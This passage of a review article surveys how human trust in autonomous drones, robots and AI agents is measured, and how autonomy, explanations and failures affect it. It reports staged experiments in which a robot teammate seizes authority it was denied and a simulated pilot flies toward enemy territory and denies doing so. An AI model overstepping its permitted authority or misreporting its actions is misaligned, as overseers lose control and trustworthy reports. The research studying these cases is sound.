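Errors in the ratings also make a model's performance difficult to judge. Bales and colleagues think several students moved the slider back and forth while still making up their minds. If a model predicts 0.6 while the slider is briefly at 0.3, the difference counts as model error, even though the prediction may be closer to the student's real attitude than the slider was.

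Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that signals from the heart, lungs, skin and eyes are not specific to trust and may reflect, for example, how engaged a person is in the task. They also cite research that used these signals to estimate workload and situation awareness as well as trust. An unreliable machine tends to change all of these at once. When the drone begins to mislabel vehicles, the operator trusts it less, but she also has more to check and more reason to worry. A model that detects only her workload could then predict her trust ratings well, but it would fail when she was busy for another reason, such as a large number of radio calls.

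Behavioural measures have the same weakness. Rindfuss and colleagues say that time spent on the map cannot be separated from workload. A study could test for this by making people busier without changing the machine. If their trust ratings stay the same but the model's estimate changes, the model is measuring workload.

### How stated trust compares with behaviour

Questionnaires and behaviour agreed only weakly as measures of trust in the results collected by Patton (2023) in a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. The 25 correlations between stated trust and how often people used automation or agreed with it ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15. Squaring that average shows that one measure accounts for about 2% of the differences in the other. The correlation of 0.71 came from an experiment with six people.

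Patton analyzed monitoring separately and found that, across three results, people who reported more trust tended to look at the automation less, with an average correlation of −0.31. In a fourth result, people had to click to see more information before accepting advice, and those who reported more trust clicked more. Including this result weakens the average correlation to −0.14.

The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a closer relationship between stated trust and what people did with an AI's advice. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

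| Stated trust compared with | Correlation | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Using automation or agreeing with it (average of 25) | 0.15 | 2% |
| Looking at the automation (average of 3) | −0.31 | 10% |
| Following an AI fact-checker's advice | 0.425 | 18% |
| Using the evidence behind that advice | −0.29 | 8% |

The fact-checking figures may be higher partly because the questionnaire asked about people's intentions as well as their beliefs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same correlations but treats the scales as a measure of "subjective reliance" instead of trust. If that interpretation is right, 0.425 measures how well people's reports of relying on the AI match what they did, and is weaker evidence about trust.

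*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later review of this literature, again found that the correlation across people was quite low. A takeover rate or an agreement rate presented as a "trust score" is therefore a poor estimate of how much trust the person would report.

### Which disagreements are errors

Some of the gap comes from imperfect measurement. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

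observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the differences in scores that is not random. Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.5. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and a count of a few decisions has a reliability of 0.4, researchers would observe a correlation of 0.30. For the observed correlation to fall to 0.15, the reliability of the behavioural measure would have to be 0.1, meaning that 90% of the differences in its scores were random. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap unless the true correlation is fairly low.

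People use rating scales differently, which also makes it hard to compare them with one another. Suppose operators A and B each work with a good drone and a bad one.

| | Trust in the good drone | Labels accepted | Trust in the bad drone | Labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 6 of 7 | 60 of 100 | 5 of 7 | 40 of 100 |
| Operator B | 4 of 7 | 80 of 100 | 3 of 7 | 60 of 100 |

Each operator relies more on the drone she trusts more. But operator A rates each drone higher than the other operator does and accepts fewer of its labels, so a comparison between operators makes it look as if trust reduces reliance. Patton's averages are all comparisons between people, so they don't rule out a closer link within each person. That link matters more to someone who wants to know whether an operator's trust has just fallen.

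Experiments that change the automation's reliability show more clearly whether trust and reliance move together. Patton and Wickens found that both trust and dependence (their word for reliance) rose with reliability, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* reports a different result. The automation got better for one group and worse for another, and participants' reliance rose and fell with its reliability, but their stated trust did not change. The questions may have been too coarse to detect a change, or participants may have judged each piece of advice on its merits without revising their general opinion of the automation. Participants also had to answer before seeing the advice, which the researchers think may have affected how they viewed it.

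Other disagreements would remain even if every measure were perfect. As Raees and Papangelis note, a person may have to rely on a system she does not trust highly. Task difficulty can also move trust and reliance in opposite directions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that when images become harder to read, people may depend more on an automated aid because they doubt their own judgement. The aid may also make more visible errors on those images, which lowers their trust in it. An operator who accepts more of the drone's labels in fog but reports less trust in it may therefore be describing her attitude accurately.

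Patton's own experiments, which included managing a simulated warehouse and detecting hostile ships, support this explanation. People used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves, and how hard they found the task also affected how much they used it. In two other studies that Patton describes, people looked at the automated task less as they became busier. Their trust stayed the same in one study and fell in the other, so less checking was not a sign of more trust in either.

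### Low trust and high reliance among students

The measures diverge most in interviews. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students thought aloud as they chose between pairs of explanations of electrical engineering, one written by a person and one by an AI. They first saw the explanations without labels, and later with labels that were correct in one round and swapped in another. Some of the human explanations and some of the AI explanations were deliberately wrong.

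Students trusted teaching assistants and instructors to know the subject but avoided asking them because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They distrusted AI because it makes things up and is weak at mathematics, yet used it often because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student who called it "terrible at math" also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

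These are plausible reasons for trust and reliance to differ, and a questionnaire about the AI's accuracy would miss them. But the evidence of reliance is the students' own accounts. Pal and colleagues did not record how often the students used AI or whether they accepted its answers. Students can also use a chatbot without believing it. One said he could check the AI's answers in private, which is closer to cautious use than to over-reliance. The study covered eight students from one field, so it shows that this pattern exists but not how common it is. It is also too small to support the researchers' stronger claim that trust and reliance operate independently.

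If the pattern is common, making an AI more accurate might raise students' trust without changing how often they use it. Making it easier to ask a teaching assistant anonymously might change how often students use the AI but not how much they trust it.

### A toolkit that combines the measures

Since each method misses something, some researchers collect several kinds of data at once. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* (Ficke, Addis and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit for an hour-long simulated search-and-rescue mission. The participant and two subteams, each with a drone and a ground vehicle, search houses for survivors, enemies and explosives. The drones can reach rooftops and the vehicles can clear rubble, neither of which the participant can do. An agent fails at about 10, 30 or 50 minutes, depending on the condition. For example, participants learn that it missed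 a bomb and that civilians died.

The researchers chose their measures using eight criteria. These include cost, effort, reliability, how well a measure separates trust from other states, how well it explains why trust changed, how often it provides data, and how little it disturbs the task.

| Measure | When | How the researchers interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-item trust and distrust scale | Before, halfway through and after the mission | Trust in the agents' competence |
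| One question about each agent and the whole team | Every ten minutes | Changes in trust during the mission |
| Accepting or ignoring an agent's request for help | At each request | Accepting suggests trust |
| Opening the performance statistics | Whenever the participant does so | More checking suggests less trust |
| Nudging an agent to work faster or more carefully | Whenever the participant does so | More nudging suggests less trust |
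| Time taken to answer an agent | At each message | Faster answers suggest less trust |
| Heart activity and skin conductance | Continuously | When trust may have shifted, and by how much |

Combining the measures can help explain a change in trust. If a participant's trust rating drops between minutes 30 and 40, the ratings alone don't show what happened in between. A jump in skin conductance at minute 31, followed by repeated checks of one drone's statistics, would suggest which event and which agent caused the drop. Ficke and colleagues treat the physiological data only as a marker to read alongside the other measures. This is more cautious than estimating trust from sensors, and the caution is appropriate because the signals have several possible causes.

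The interpretations in the table are still assumptions. A participant may answer an agent quickly because she has little else to do, or accept its request because the mission can't succeed without it. News of civilian deaths would probably raise anyone's skin conductance, whether or not an agent was to blame. A version of the mission with the same bad news but no agent at fault would help separate shock from lost trust.

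Ficke and colleagues described the toolkit while they were still collecting data, before they had tested its validity. They planned to check whether the behavioural and physiological measures correlate with the questionnaires, and whether they measure something distinct from other qualities such as team cohesion. A high correlation would be encouraging, but a low one would be hard to interpret, because sound measures of reliance and trust can give different results.

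## Experiments that vary the teammate's autonomy

To find out whether a machine's autonomy changes people's trust in it, researchers have to vary the autonomy and keep the machine otherwise the same. Few have done so, and *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) describes the effect of autonomy levels on trust as scarcely explored.

Most of the 76 studies that O'Neill reviewed in 2022 took place in laboratories, and Chen, Yoon and colleagues point out in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) that this limits how far the findings apply to real work. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* covers 104 empirical studies of human-AI teaming from 2015 to 2025, but its selection rules differ from O'Neill's, so comparing the two counts doesn't show how much the literature has grown since O'Neill's review.

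*Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, cites O'Neill's review for the finding that unreliable agents add to people's workload. It also cites research showing that teams with agents can perform as well as all-human teams but often communicate and coordinate worse. Performance has tended to be best at intermediate levels of autonomy. In a 2002 experiment with several simulated drones, Ruff and colleagues found the largest performance gains when the drones asked for consent before acting, and lower performance when operators did everything themselves or the drones acted alone.

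### Four drones at four levels of autonomy

In the simulated mission of *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a participant and four drones searched several desert roads for enemy soldiers, and the participant then chose a road for a supply convoy. The drones flew themselves and photographed the soldiers they detected. How much they helped to label each soldier depended on their level of autonomy. They gave no help at the manual level, suggested a label at the advice level, offered a label for the participant to confirm at the consent level, and had already entered a label at the veto level. Each level was used in a five-minute mission.

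The drones were equally reliable throughout. In each mission they missed two of 26 targets, and in every condition except manual they mislabelled two of the 24 they found. Participants knew beforehand that the drones would be right about 90% of the time. After each mission they rated their trust on a ten-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". The researchers also counted the photographs participants took by hand and treated these as a sign of distrust. The table shows the other results for the 41 people in the analysis. Workload is the score on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire.

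| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| People who chose a wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The consent and veto levels led to better identification, less work and less distress than the manual and advice levels. But trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four levels (*p* = 0.26), as would be expected if trust was calibrated. The drones were equally accurate at every level, and participants had been told how accurate they were, so they had little reason to change their opinion.

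Participants took the most photographs in the advice condition, followed by consent. The difference between levels was significant by itself (*p* = 0.039), but a joint test of ratings and photographs fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). The photographs are also a poor measure of trust in the labels, because people took them to catch soldiers the drones had missed, and the drones missed the same number at every level. The researchers acknowledge that free time matters too, since someone busy labelling soldiers has little time to photograph more. They suspect that complacency explains why participants took fewer photographs in the veto condition despite having time.

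The researchers added to the uncertainty by removing six people as outliers, because their trust ratings and photograph counts were at least two standard deviations from the average. These may have been the people who reacted most strongly to the drones. Results with and without them would show whether removing them changed the findings.

Some of the benefit of higher autonomy may have come from the screen design. In both the advice and consent conditions, the participant made the final decision about every target. Under consent, the label was already selected, and the message said that a drone had "marked" the target instead of what it "thinks" the target is. Yet accuracy was four percentage points higher under consent, and workload was nearly seven points lower. This counts as a step up in autonomy on the ten-step scale, but participants may simply have liked having one less thing to click.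 One participant praised consent because the preselected choice "saved a lot of time and attention".

A more recent experiment, *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, also suggests that partial help may not save much work. Its 28 participants rated full automation as more usable and much less demanding than manual control, but they did not find shared control significantly easier than manual control (*p* = 0.33).

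*Teammates Instead of Tools* recommends consent because it reduced workload while keeping people involved. The evidence that veto made people careless is weaker. More people left wrong labels uncorrected as autonomy rose, but the researchers report no significance test for this. The road choices are also inconclusive, because even the largest gap, four wrong choices against none, could be due to chance (*p* = 0.125 on an exact test).

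If the score covers all 26 targets, participants in the veto condition added roughly one correct target per mission. Their average was 88.5%, while someone who never touched the controls would have ended with 22 correct, or about 85%. A five-minute mission is too short to show whether people would keep checking after weeks of mostly correct labels, which was Bainbridge's concern.

### Deciding who makes moral decisions

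*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Delft, varied robots' autonomy over decisions about people's safety. In the main experiment, 72 participants each worked with two simulated firefighting robots, one after the other, in a burning building with 14 offices. The decisions included whether to evacuate a victim or put out the fire first, and whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured person.

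The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. It kept decisions below a certain threshold and passed the others to the participant, who could also take a decision from the robot or hand one back. The estimates came from formulas fitted to a survey of 54 people, using scenarios based on advice from the Rotterdam fire brigade. For sending in firefighters when the building is hotter than the safety limit and the victim is far from the source of the fire, the formula becomes

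sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes until the building may collapse)

The less autonomous robot handed over decisions above 3.5, and the more autonomous one only those above 5.0.

| Minutes left | Sensitivity | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.47 | Decides | Decides |
| 40 | 4.47 | Hands over | Decides |
| 20 | 5.47 | Hands over | Hands over |

Overall, the less autonomous robot handed over 71% of decisions and the more autonomous one 19%. Both otherwise followed the same firefighting rules.

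Participants rated the robots on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which scores capacity trust and moral trust separately. Average capacity trust was 5.92 out of 7 for the less autonomous robot and 5.65 for the more autonomous one, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.34). Average moral trust was 5.81 and 5.44 respectively, a significant difference (*p* < 0.005). Participants therefore thought the two robots about equally capable but considered the one that made more moral decisions itself somewhat less ethical, a distinction that a single trust score might have hidden.

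Verhagen concludes that people prefer more involvement to more autonomy. Participants did more often override the more autonomous robot's choices about who should decide. But only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the robots, although one handed over nearly four times as many decisions as the other. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot (less than a third of the whole sample), 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. Most participants were in their twenties or early thirties, and they came from the university or through personal contacts, so experienced firefighters might have different preferences.

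### Turning meaningful human control into a score

Verhagen also tried to measure meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its actions be traceable to responsible people. In an earlier online focus group on how to measure this for firefighting robots, experts regarded meaningful human control as a matter of degree and saw no sense in setting a minimum score. They also warned that one good or bad outcome proves little, since a person in full control can still make a mistake.

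The experts considered missed interventions more important than unnecessary ones, because an operator who intervenes unnecessarily still keeps responsibility. Suppose an operator should step in ten times, does so eight times, and also steps in four times without need. Her hit rate is 80% (8 of 10), while 67% of her interventions (8 of 12) are necessary. By the experts' reasoning, the hit rate is the better measure of her control.

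The experiment with 72 participants scored five aspects of control, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

- how much control people felt they had,
- how well they answered questions about the situation,
- how well they answered questions about the robot's behaviour,
- how often they intervened correctly or correctly left the robot alone,
- how they judged their own and the robot's moral responsibility.

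The final score is the lowest of the five. If a participant scores 0.70, 0.75, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.75, her score for meaningful human control is 0.50, because she does not understand the robot well. Training her to intervene better would not change that score. Using the lowest score makes the measure strict and helps identify what needs fixing, but it discards most of the information, which is why the focus group had advised looking at the separate scores.

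Participants averaged 0.51 with the less autonomous robot and 0.47 with the more autonomous one. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it may partly reflect how the researchers defined a correct intervention. They held that people should make any decision with a sensitivity above 4.2, because respondents in the earlier survey became uncomfortable above that level. The less autonomous robot handed over everything above 3.5, so a participant who never intervened would get full marks for intervening correctly. With the more autonomous robot, the same participant would lose marks for every decision the robot made between 4.2 and 5.0.

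Participants did struggle with those decisions and took over only 27% of them on average. Correct intervention was the lowest of the five scores in 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot, but in only 1% with the less autonomous one. The measure also lowered participants' scores for taking over less sensitive decisions, although the experts had said that unnecessary interventions matter little. Understanding of the robot was the most common weak point overall, in 39% of cases, and reducing a robot's autonomy would not necessarily improve it.

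Verhagen then compared two ways of controlling a real robot, using a blurred camera to imitate smoke. In one, the person drove the robot with a joystick. In the other, the robot proposed three destinations, explained them, and drove itself to the one the person chose. The four people who used the robot in person liked the more autonomous system, but 26 people who judged from video scored it worse than the joystick on workload, awareness of the situation and usability. The contrast is only suggestive, because both groups were small and one gave comments while the other gave ratings. Still, it raises doubts about using video to study control, because viewers don't experience the work that autonomy saves or the loss of direct control.

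### When an agent explains more

Autonomous machines often have to explain their decisions so that the people who no longer make those decisions can follow them. In 2024, Allyson Hauptman and her colleagues tested whether explanations matter more when an AI teammate has more autonomy. They varied the teammate's autonomy and how much it explained, and measured how trustworthy and competent people thought it was. Participants rated the agent that explained less as more trustworthy and more competent.

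The researchers then held participatory design sessions, in which people discussed what they would want from such a teammate. They wanted different explanations at different times, depending on what the team needed to know. Someone who has to act on a decision may want reasons for it, but the same explanation may only distract a teammate with another job. An agent that explains everything to everyone can therefore seem less competent than one that works quietly.

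Explanations may also draw attention to the AI's weaknesses. The search drone's report of "enemy" looks confident on its own, but if the drone adds that it relied on the vehicle's shape in poor light, the operator has two reasons to doubt it. Her lower trust might then be better calibrated, but comparing average ratings can't show this.

Verhagen's firefighting experiment supports the idea that explanations can change what people do without raising trust. One group saw only basic information about each decision. Another also saw how much each feature, such as the temperature, had contributed to the robot's estimate of moral sensitivity. A third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option instead. The explanations had no significant effect on capacity trust or moral trust, but people who saw the consequences took decisions away from the robot more often. With the more autonomous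 robot, they did this more and more as sensitivity rose above about 4.1, a trend the other two groups didn't show.

When asked why they had stepped in, people who saw the consequences often mentioned human control and responsibility, but nobody given only basic information did. Although the type of explanation was only weakly associated with behaviour overall (Cramér's V = 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1), seeing the consequences seems to have reminded some people that the decision was theirs. Measuring only trust would have missed this, because the explanation had no apparent effect on trust.

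### Repairing trust by giving up authority

A machine that loses people's trust by taking too much authority might regain it by giving some back. Kroon tested this with 30 participants in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Each participant led two robots. HelperBot followed the participant and obeyed commands, while RescueBot searched by itself and had to ask before using HelperBot. About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot broke this rule and ordered HelperBot to assist it.

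RescueBot then promised every participant that it would do better. For half of them, it also gave up authority. Instead of announcing "I will remove the stones", it recommended removing them and let the participant decide. These participants also got a button that stopped RescueBot from asking HelperBot for help. All participants completed a 14-item version of Schaefer's trust scale after two minutes, after the breach, and at the end.

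| Average trust | After two minutes | After the breach | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and less authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust continued to fall in both groups after the repair. Kroon reports an average drop of 1.4 points with the promise alone and 5.9 points with reduced authority, although the averages in the table imply 6.6 for the second group. The difference between the groups was not significant (*p* = 0.15).

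With 15 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only a very large effect. A standard test comparing groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.06 standard deviations. That was about 12 points here, because the changes in trust had a standard deviation of about 11.4 points. Average trust had fallen by only about four points between the first two measurements. Even if reduced authority had restored all of that loss and the promise none of it, the experiment would have had only about a one in six chance of detecting the difference. A reliable test of a four-point effect would need nearly 120 people in each group.

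A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of reducing authority, compared with the promise alone, runs from −13 to +4 points. Reducing authority may therefore have done considerable harm or a little good, but the data don't fit well with a large benefit.

It is also unclear how much of the decline came from the breach. No group worked with a RescueBot that behaved properly throughout, so trust might have fallen anyway as people discovered the robots' faults. The simulation slowed badly as the mission went on, and several participants complained about slow robots. Others missed messages in the chat window and thought the robots had stopped responding. Some participants did not seem to regard RescueBot's action as a breach, and one wrote afterwards that the robots "acted and performed 100% on my decisions".

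Giving people back authority also gives them more work. Participants in that group had to make decisions that RescueBot had been making, and if they barred it from using HelperBot, they might have to help it themselves. Nine of the 15 used the button to impose a ban, and eight of those nine later lifted it at least once. Kroon suggests that the button may have reminded people of the breach and that the extra workload may have slowed the recovery of trust. The data do not support the workload explanation, because the two groups reported similar workloads and, in the group where RescueBot's authority was reduced, people who reported more workload tended to recover more trust (a correlation of 0.56).

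A future experiment could have RescueBot give up authority without its promise or its button, and could include another group that sees no breach. This would separate the effect of having more control from the effect of being reminded why people need it.

### Involving users in an AI agent's plan

The drones and robots in these experiments followed fixed rules. An agent built on a large language model can write its own plan for a task and then carry it out step by step, so designers can involve the user in the planning, the execution or both. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied whether users took part in each stage. Its 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill.

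The agent did well when it had a good plan and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people could easily misplace their trust in a plan that looked plausible. This is a problem for any system that asks for approval of a plan and then runs by itself, because the user has seen only a description of the work when approving it. A travel plan may list sensible steps and still use the wrong date in one of them. The mistake is easier to see in the booking form, but a user who has left execution to the agent is no longer looking when the form appears.

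Involving people at both stages is not always safer, because a person who edits a good plan can make it worse, and one who has to approve every step may start approving without reading. Asking for approval would be more useful where a mistake is costly and visible, such as just before a payment. The participants risked no money of their own, so they may have been less attentive than they would be with a real booking.

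### When autonomy changes trust

Neither the drone experiment nor the firefighting experiment found that a machine's level of autonomy had a significant effect on people's trust in its competence. In both, the machine was equally capable at each level. If people see autonomy as a rule about who decides, they have no reason to think that a more autonomous machine is better at its job. However, small effects may have gone undetected, and many participants in the firefighting study did not notice that the robots' autonomy differed.

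Moral trust is the clearest exception. It fell when a firefighting robot kept more of the sensitive decisions, even though people thought it about as capable as the other robot. The subject of the decisions probably matters, because people may be happy to let a machine label photographs but not decide who goes into a burning building. How the machine gets its authority may also matter. RescueBot took a decision that belonged to the human leader, whereas in a 2015 experiment by Matthew Gombolay and colleagues, described by Kroon, a robot was given a share in deciding who did what. Giving that robot more authority increased people's trust in it and their willingness to work with it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that this was the reason, but an experiment could easily compare the same degree of autonomy when people grant it and when the machine takes it.

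More autonomy can also leave trust unchanged because people see fewer of the machine's mistakes. In the veto condition of the drone experiment, wrong labels went straight into a list of solved cases, and people who did not open the list could not discover them. Their trust would have been the same whether the drones mislabelled two soldiers or five. Verhagen's dissertation also includes early evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they act jointly with a machine, perhaps because they then see what it gets wrong. An operator who has given the drone more autonomy may therefore need to check some of its labels at random, even if her trust in it has not changed.

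## Wizard of Oz studies

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays part or all of the machine, so researchers can study an AI teammate that nobody has built yet. Kroon and Verhagen, by contrast, had to program their robots before anyone could work with them. The method takes its name from L. Frank Baum's 1900 novel, in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man behind a screen. In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, a researcher who played the wizard in an early study recalls sitting behind a real curtain. Pettersson and Wik (2014) list examples of the method going back to 1971.

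### How the method works

Researchers can use a Wizard of Oz study to learn how an operator would work with a machine that doesn't exist yet, such as a search drone that discusses its labels in plain English. The operator sits at a ground station and exchanges typed messages with what she believes is the drone's software. In another room, a researcher called the wizard watches the same video and types the drone's replies.

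Researchers first decide whether the wizard will control the whole teammate or only one function, such as answering questions, while software does the rest. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 such experiments on human-robot interaction, published from 2001 to 2011. The wizard handled verbal processing in 72% of them and non-verbal processing in 48%.

Next, the researchers write a script that limits the wizard, who would otherwise help as a human colleague would. It sets what the drone may say and when, and how it makes decisions. A good script also limits what the wizard may understand. If the operator types "check the thing by the barn again", the wizard knows she means the truck from a minute ago. The planned software might not, in which case the wizard has to reply that the drone does not understand. Riek found that 91% of the experiments limited what the wizard could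 produce, but only 11% limited what the wizard could recognise. Many of those robots may therefore have understood people better than any machine of the time could.

The participants then hear a cover story, usually that they will be working with an autonomous system, and learn how to communicate with it. The wizard also needs training, because participants will see the wizard's delays and mistakes as the machine's. Only 5.4% of the experiments in Riek's review reported training the wizard beforehand, and only 3.7% reported measuring the wizard's errors.

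In the debriefing, the researchers tell participants about the hidden person and explain the reason for the deception. The debriefing is also the best time to find out whether anyone had guessed, provided the researchers ask before they reveal the truth.

Riek proposed guidelines for reporting Wizard of Oz studies because so many papers left details out. Readers can check for the same points she did: what the wizard controlled, how the researchers limited what the wizard could recognize and produce, how they trained the wizard and counted errors, and whether they used the results to improve the design and test it again. Only 24% of the experiments reported improving and retesting the design, although improving a design is one of the method's original purposes.

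The method is cheaper than building a machine, which is the advantage Porcheron (2020) describes. Cooke argued in a keynote that it lets the team's needs drive the development of autonomy, so that engineers do not build an agent and then discover that nobody can work with it. The method also lets researchers control failures. A wizard can misunderstand the same message at the same point in every session, which would be hard to arrange with real software.

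### Robotic combat vehicles in Minecraft

In a 2022 experiment sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, wizards simulated only part of the machine. The 66 participants formed 22 teams of three and carried out reconnaissance in the video game Minecraft. Two members, called Blue 1 and Blue 2, each operated a robotic combat vehicle, and the third, Blue 6, coordinated the mission. Everyone took part from a different location and talked over a video call.

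Two experimenters shadowed the vehicles' controls and performed their autonomous functions. For example, they notified an operator when possible infantry came into view, or zoomed in on them automatically. A third experimenter played the mission commander. After 45 minutes of hands-on training, each team completed two missions, each with three phases of 12 to 16 minutes.

In phase 3 one vehicle broke down, and the other had to drive to it for the repair. In phase 6 one vehicle could no longer see more than three blocks ahead, so the other had to lead it to the pick-up point. After every phase, participants rated the statement "I can rely on my team" from 1 to 7, and did the same for statements about their vehicle, the other operator and Blue 6. The analysis covered the two vehicle operators.

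| Average rating | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Phase 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 1, own vehicle | 6.23 | 6.14 | 4.95 | 5.73 | 6.18 | 5.91 |
| Blue 2, own vehicle | 6.55 | 6.45 | 5.64 | 6.09 | 6.41 | 6.27 |
| Blue 1, team | 6.50 | 6.55 | 6.50 | 6.45 | 6.45 | 6.73 |
| Blue 2, team | 6.36 | 6.36 | 6.18 | 6.41 | 6.50 | 6.59 |

Trust in the vehicle fell sharply in phase 3 and was back at its earlier level in phase 5. The smaller dip in phase 6 was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust in the team did not change significantly (*p* = 0.11). The researchers conclude that people can lose trust in an autonomous teammate without losing trust in the whole team. This is plausible, but the other team members were people who had done nothing wrong, and ratings near the top of the scale leave little room to detect change.

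The phase 3 result has an odd feature. In 18 of the 22 teams, the vehicle that broke down was Blue 2's, yet Blue 1's trust fell further. Most people in the Blue 1 role were therefore rating a vehicle that still worked. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how both groups reacted. Suppose the role itself made no difference, and a person's rating fell by *a* if her own vehicle broke down and by *b* if the other operator's did. Then

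(4*a* + 18*b*) / 22 = 1.19 for Blue 1

(18*a* + 4*b*) / 22 = 0.81 for Blue 2

which gives *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 1.3. On this assumption, operators lost more trust in a working vehicle than in a broken one.

Blue 1's trust in the working vehicle fell after the other vehicle broke down. The researchers suggest that Blue 1 blamed the working vehicle for the detour it had to make. Blue 1 may also have reasoned that two vehicles of the same type share the same faults, in which case the lower rating could be well calibrated. Lowering the rating of a sound vehicle because the mission became harder would be an error. Comparing a breakdown that needs no rescue with one that does would help to separate these explanations.

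The difference between the two operators is uncertain. The researchers say the loss of trust was confined to Blue 1, because ratings of the four entities differed significantly for Blue 1 and not for Blue 2. But a direct test of whether the pattern over the phases depended on the role found no significant effect, and Blue 2's trust fell too.

The experiment also reveals little about trust in autonomy. The failure in phase 3 was mechanical, since the vehicle could not move, and did not involve the wizards' functions of spotting infantry and zooming in. A participant would probably have rated an ordinary remote-controlled vehicle the same way. The researchers acknowledge that operators may have seen themselves as supervising a vehicle more than working with a teammate.

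### Flying a remotely piloted aircraft

Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and their colleagues have run the longest series of experiments on teams with a synthetic member. They use a simulator based on the ground station of the US Air Force's Predator drone. A navigator plans the route and sends the pilot the speed and altitude limits for each target. The pilot flies the aircraft and agrees on speed and altitude with the photographer, who takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good. The three teammates communicate only by text. The machine takes the pilot's role, which requires constant interaction with both people.

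In some of the experiments, real software flew the aircraft. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) is the final report of the project that studied this synthetic pilot, which was built on ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking. One experiment compared ten teams with the synthetic pilot, ten with an ordinary participant as pilot, and ten with a highly trained experimenter as pilot. Teams with the synthetic pilot did about as well overall as teams with an ordinary participant, but took longer to get a good photograph. Both did worse than teams with the trained experimenter.

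The software could identify the information it needed but did not anticipate what its teammates needed. Its human teammates began to do the same, asking for information more often than they offered it. The researchers call this entrainment, meaning that one member's communication habits spread to the rest of the team. A poor AI teammate can therefore make its human teammates worse at working together.

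These findings concern communication and performance, but a later experiment at Georgia Tech with the same synthetic pilot measured trust. It compared 21 teams, some with the software as pilot and some with an experimenter. In one statistical model, the synthetic pilot was associated with lower trust. But the researchers had removed one team, so the model used 11 predictors for 20 teams, and several predictors overlapped heavily. When the researchers merged the overlapping predictors into three, the model as a whole no longer predicted trust significantly (*p* = 0.19). It remains unclear whether people trusted the working synthetic pilot less than a human one.

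The best-known trust results come from experiments in which a hidden person flew the aircraft. In 2019, McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, reported on 22 teams of two participants and a trained experimenter. Participants heard that the pilot was a synthetic agent. The experimenter sat in another room and used a restricted vocabulary similar to that of the real software, and the participants had templates of messages they were allowed to send. Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes over two long sessions, one or two weeks apart. The researchers introduced three types of failure:

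- In an **automation failure**, the display that the pilot and photographer shared stopped giving proper information about a target. The team had to pass the information on by message and get a good photograph within 400 seconds.
- In an **autonomy failure**, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team needed. The people had to keep sending the correct information until the pilot responded.
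- In a **cyber-attack**, the pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied doing so. The people had to notice this and report it. It happened once, in the last ten minutes of the final mission.

Teams overcame 65% of the automation failures and 64% of the autonomy failures, but only 41% of teams overcame the cyber-attack. The attack was the only failure in which the pilot gave false information about its own actions, so the navigator or photographer had to believe the map over the pilot.

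Participants answered 25 questions about trust after missions 4 and 10. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. Participants also trusted each other more than they trusted the pilot. For instance, they agreed more strongly that they would like a way to keep an eye on the pilot (4.18) than on their human teammate (3.30).

The fall in trust may be a reasonable response, because by the second questionnaire participants had seen many more failures and the pilot had just tried to fly into enemy territory. Every team's pilot failed, so the experiment cannot show that people lose trust in an AI teammate just by spending time with it. The statistics are also weaker than the paper's wording suggests, since the overall effect of session just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). The paper also describes the direction of its rating scale in two opposite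 ways, and its conclusions hold only if 5 meant strong agreement.

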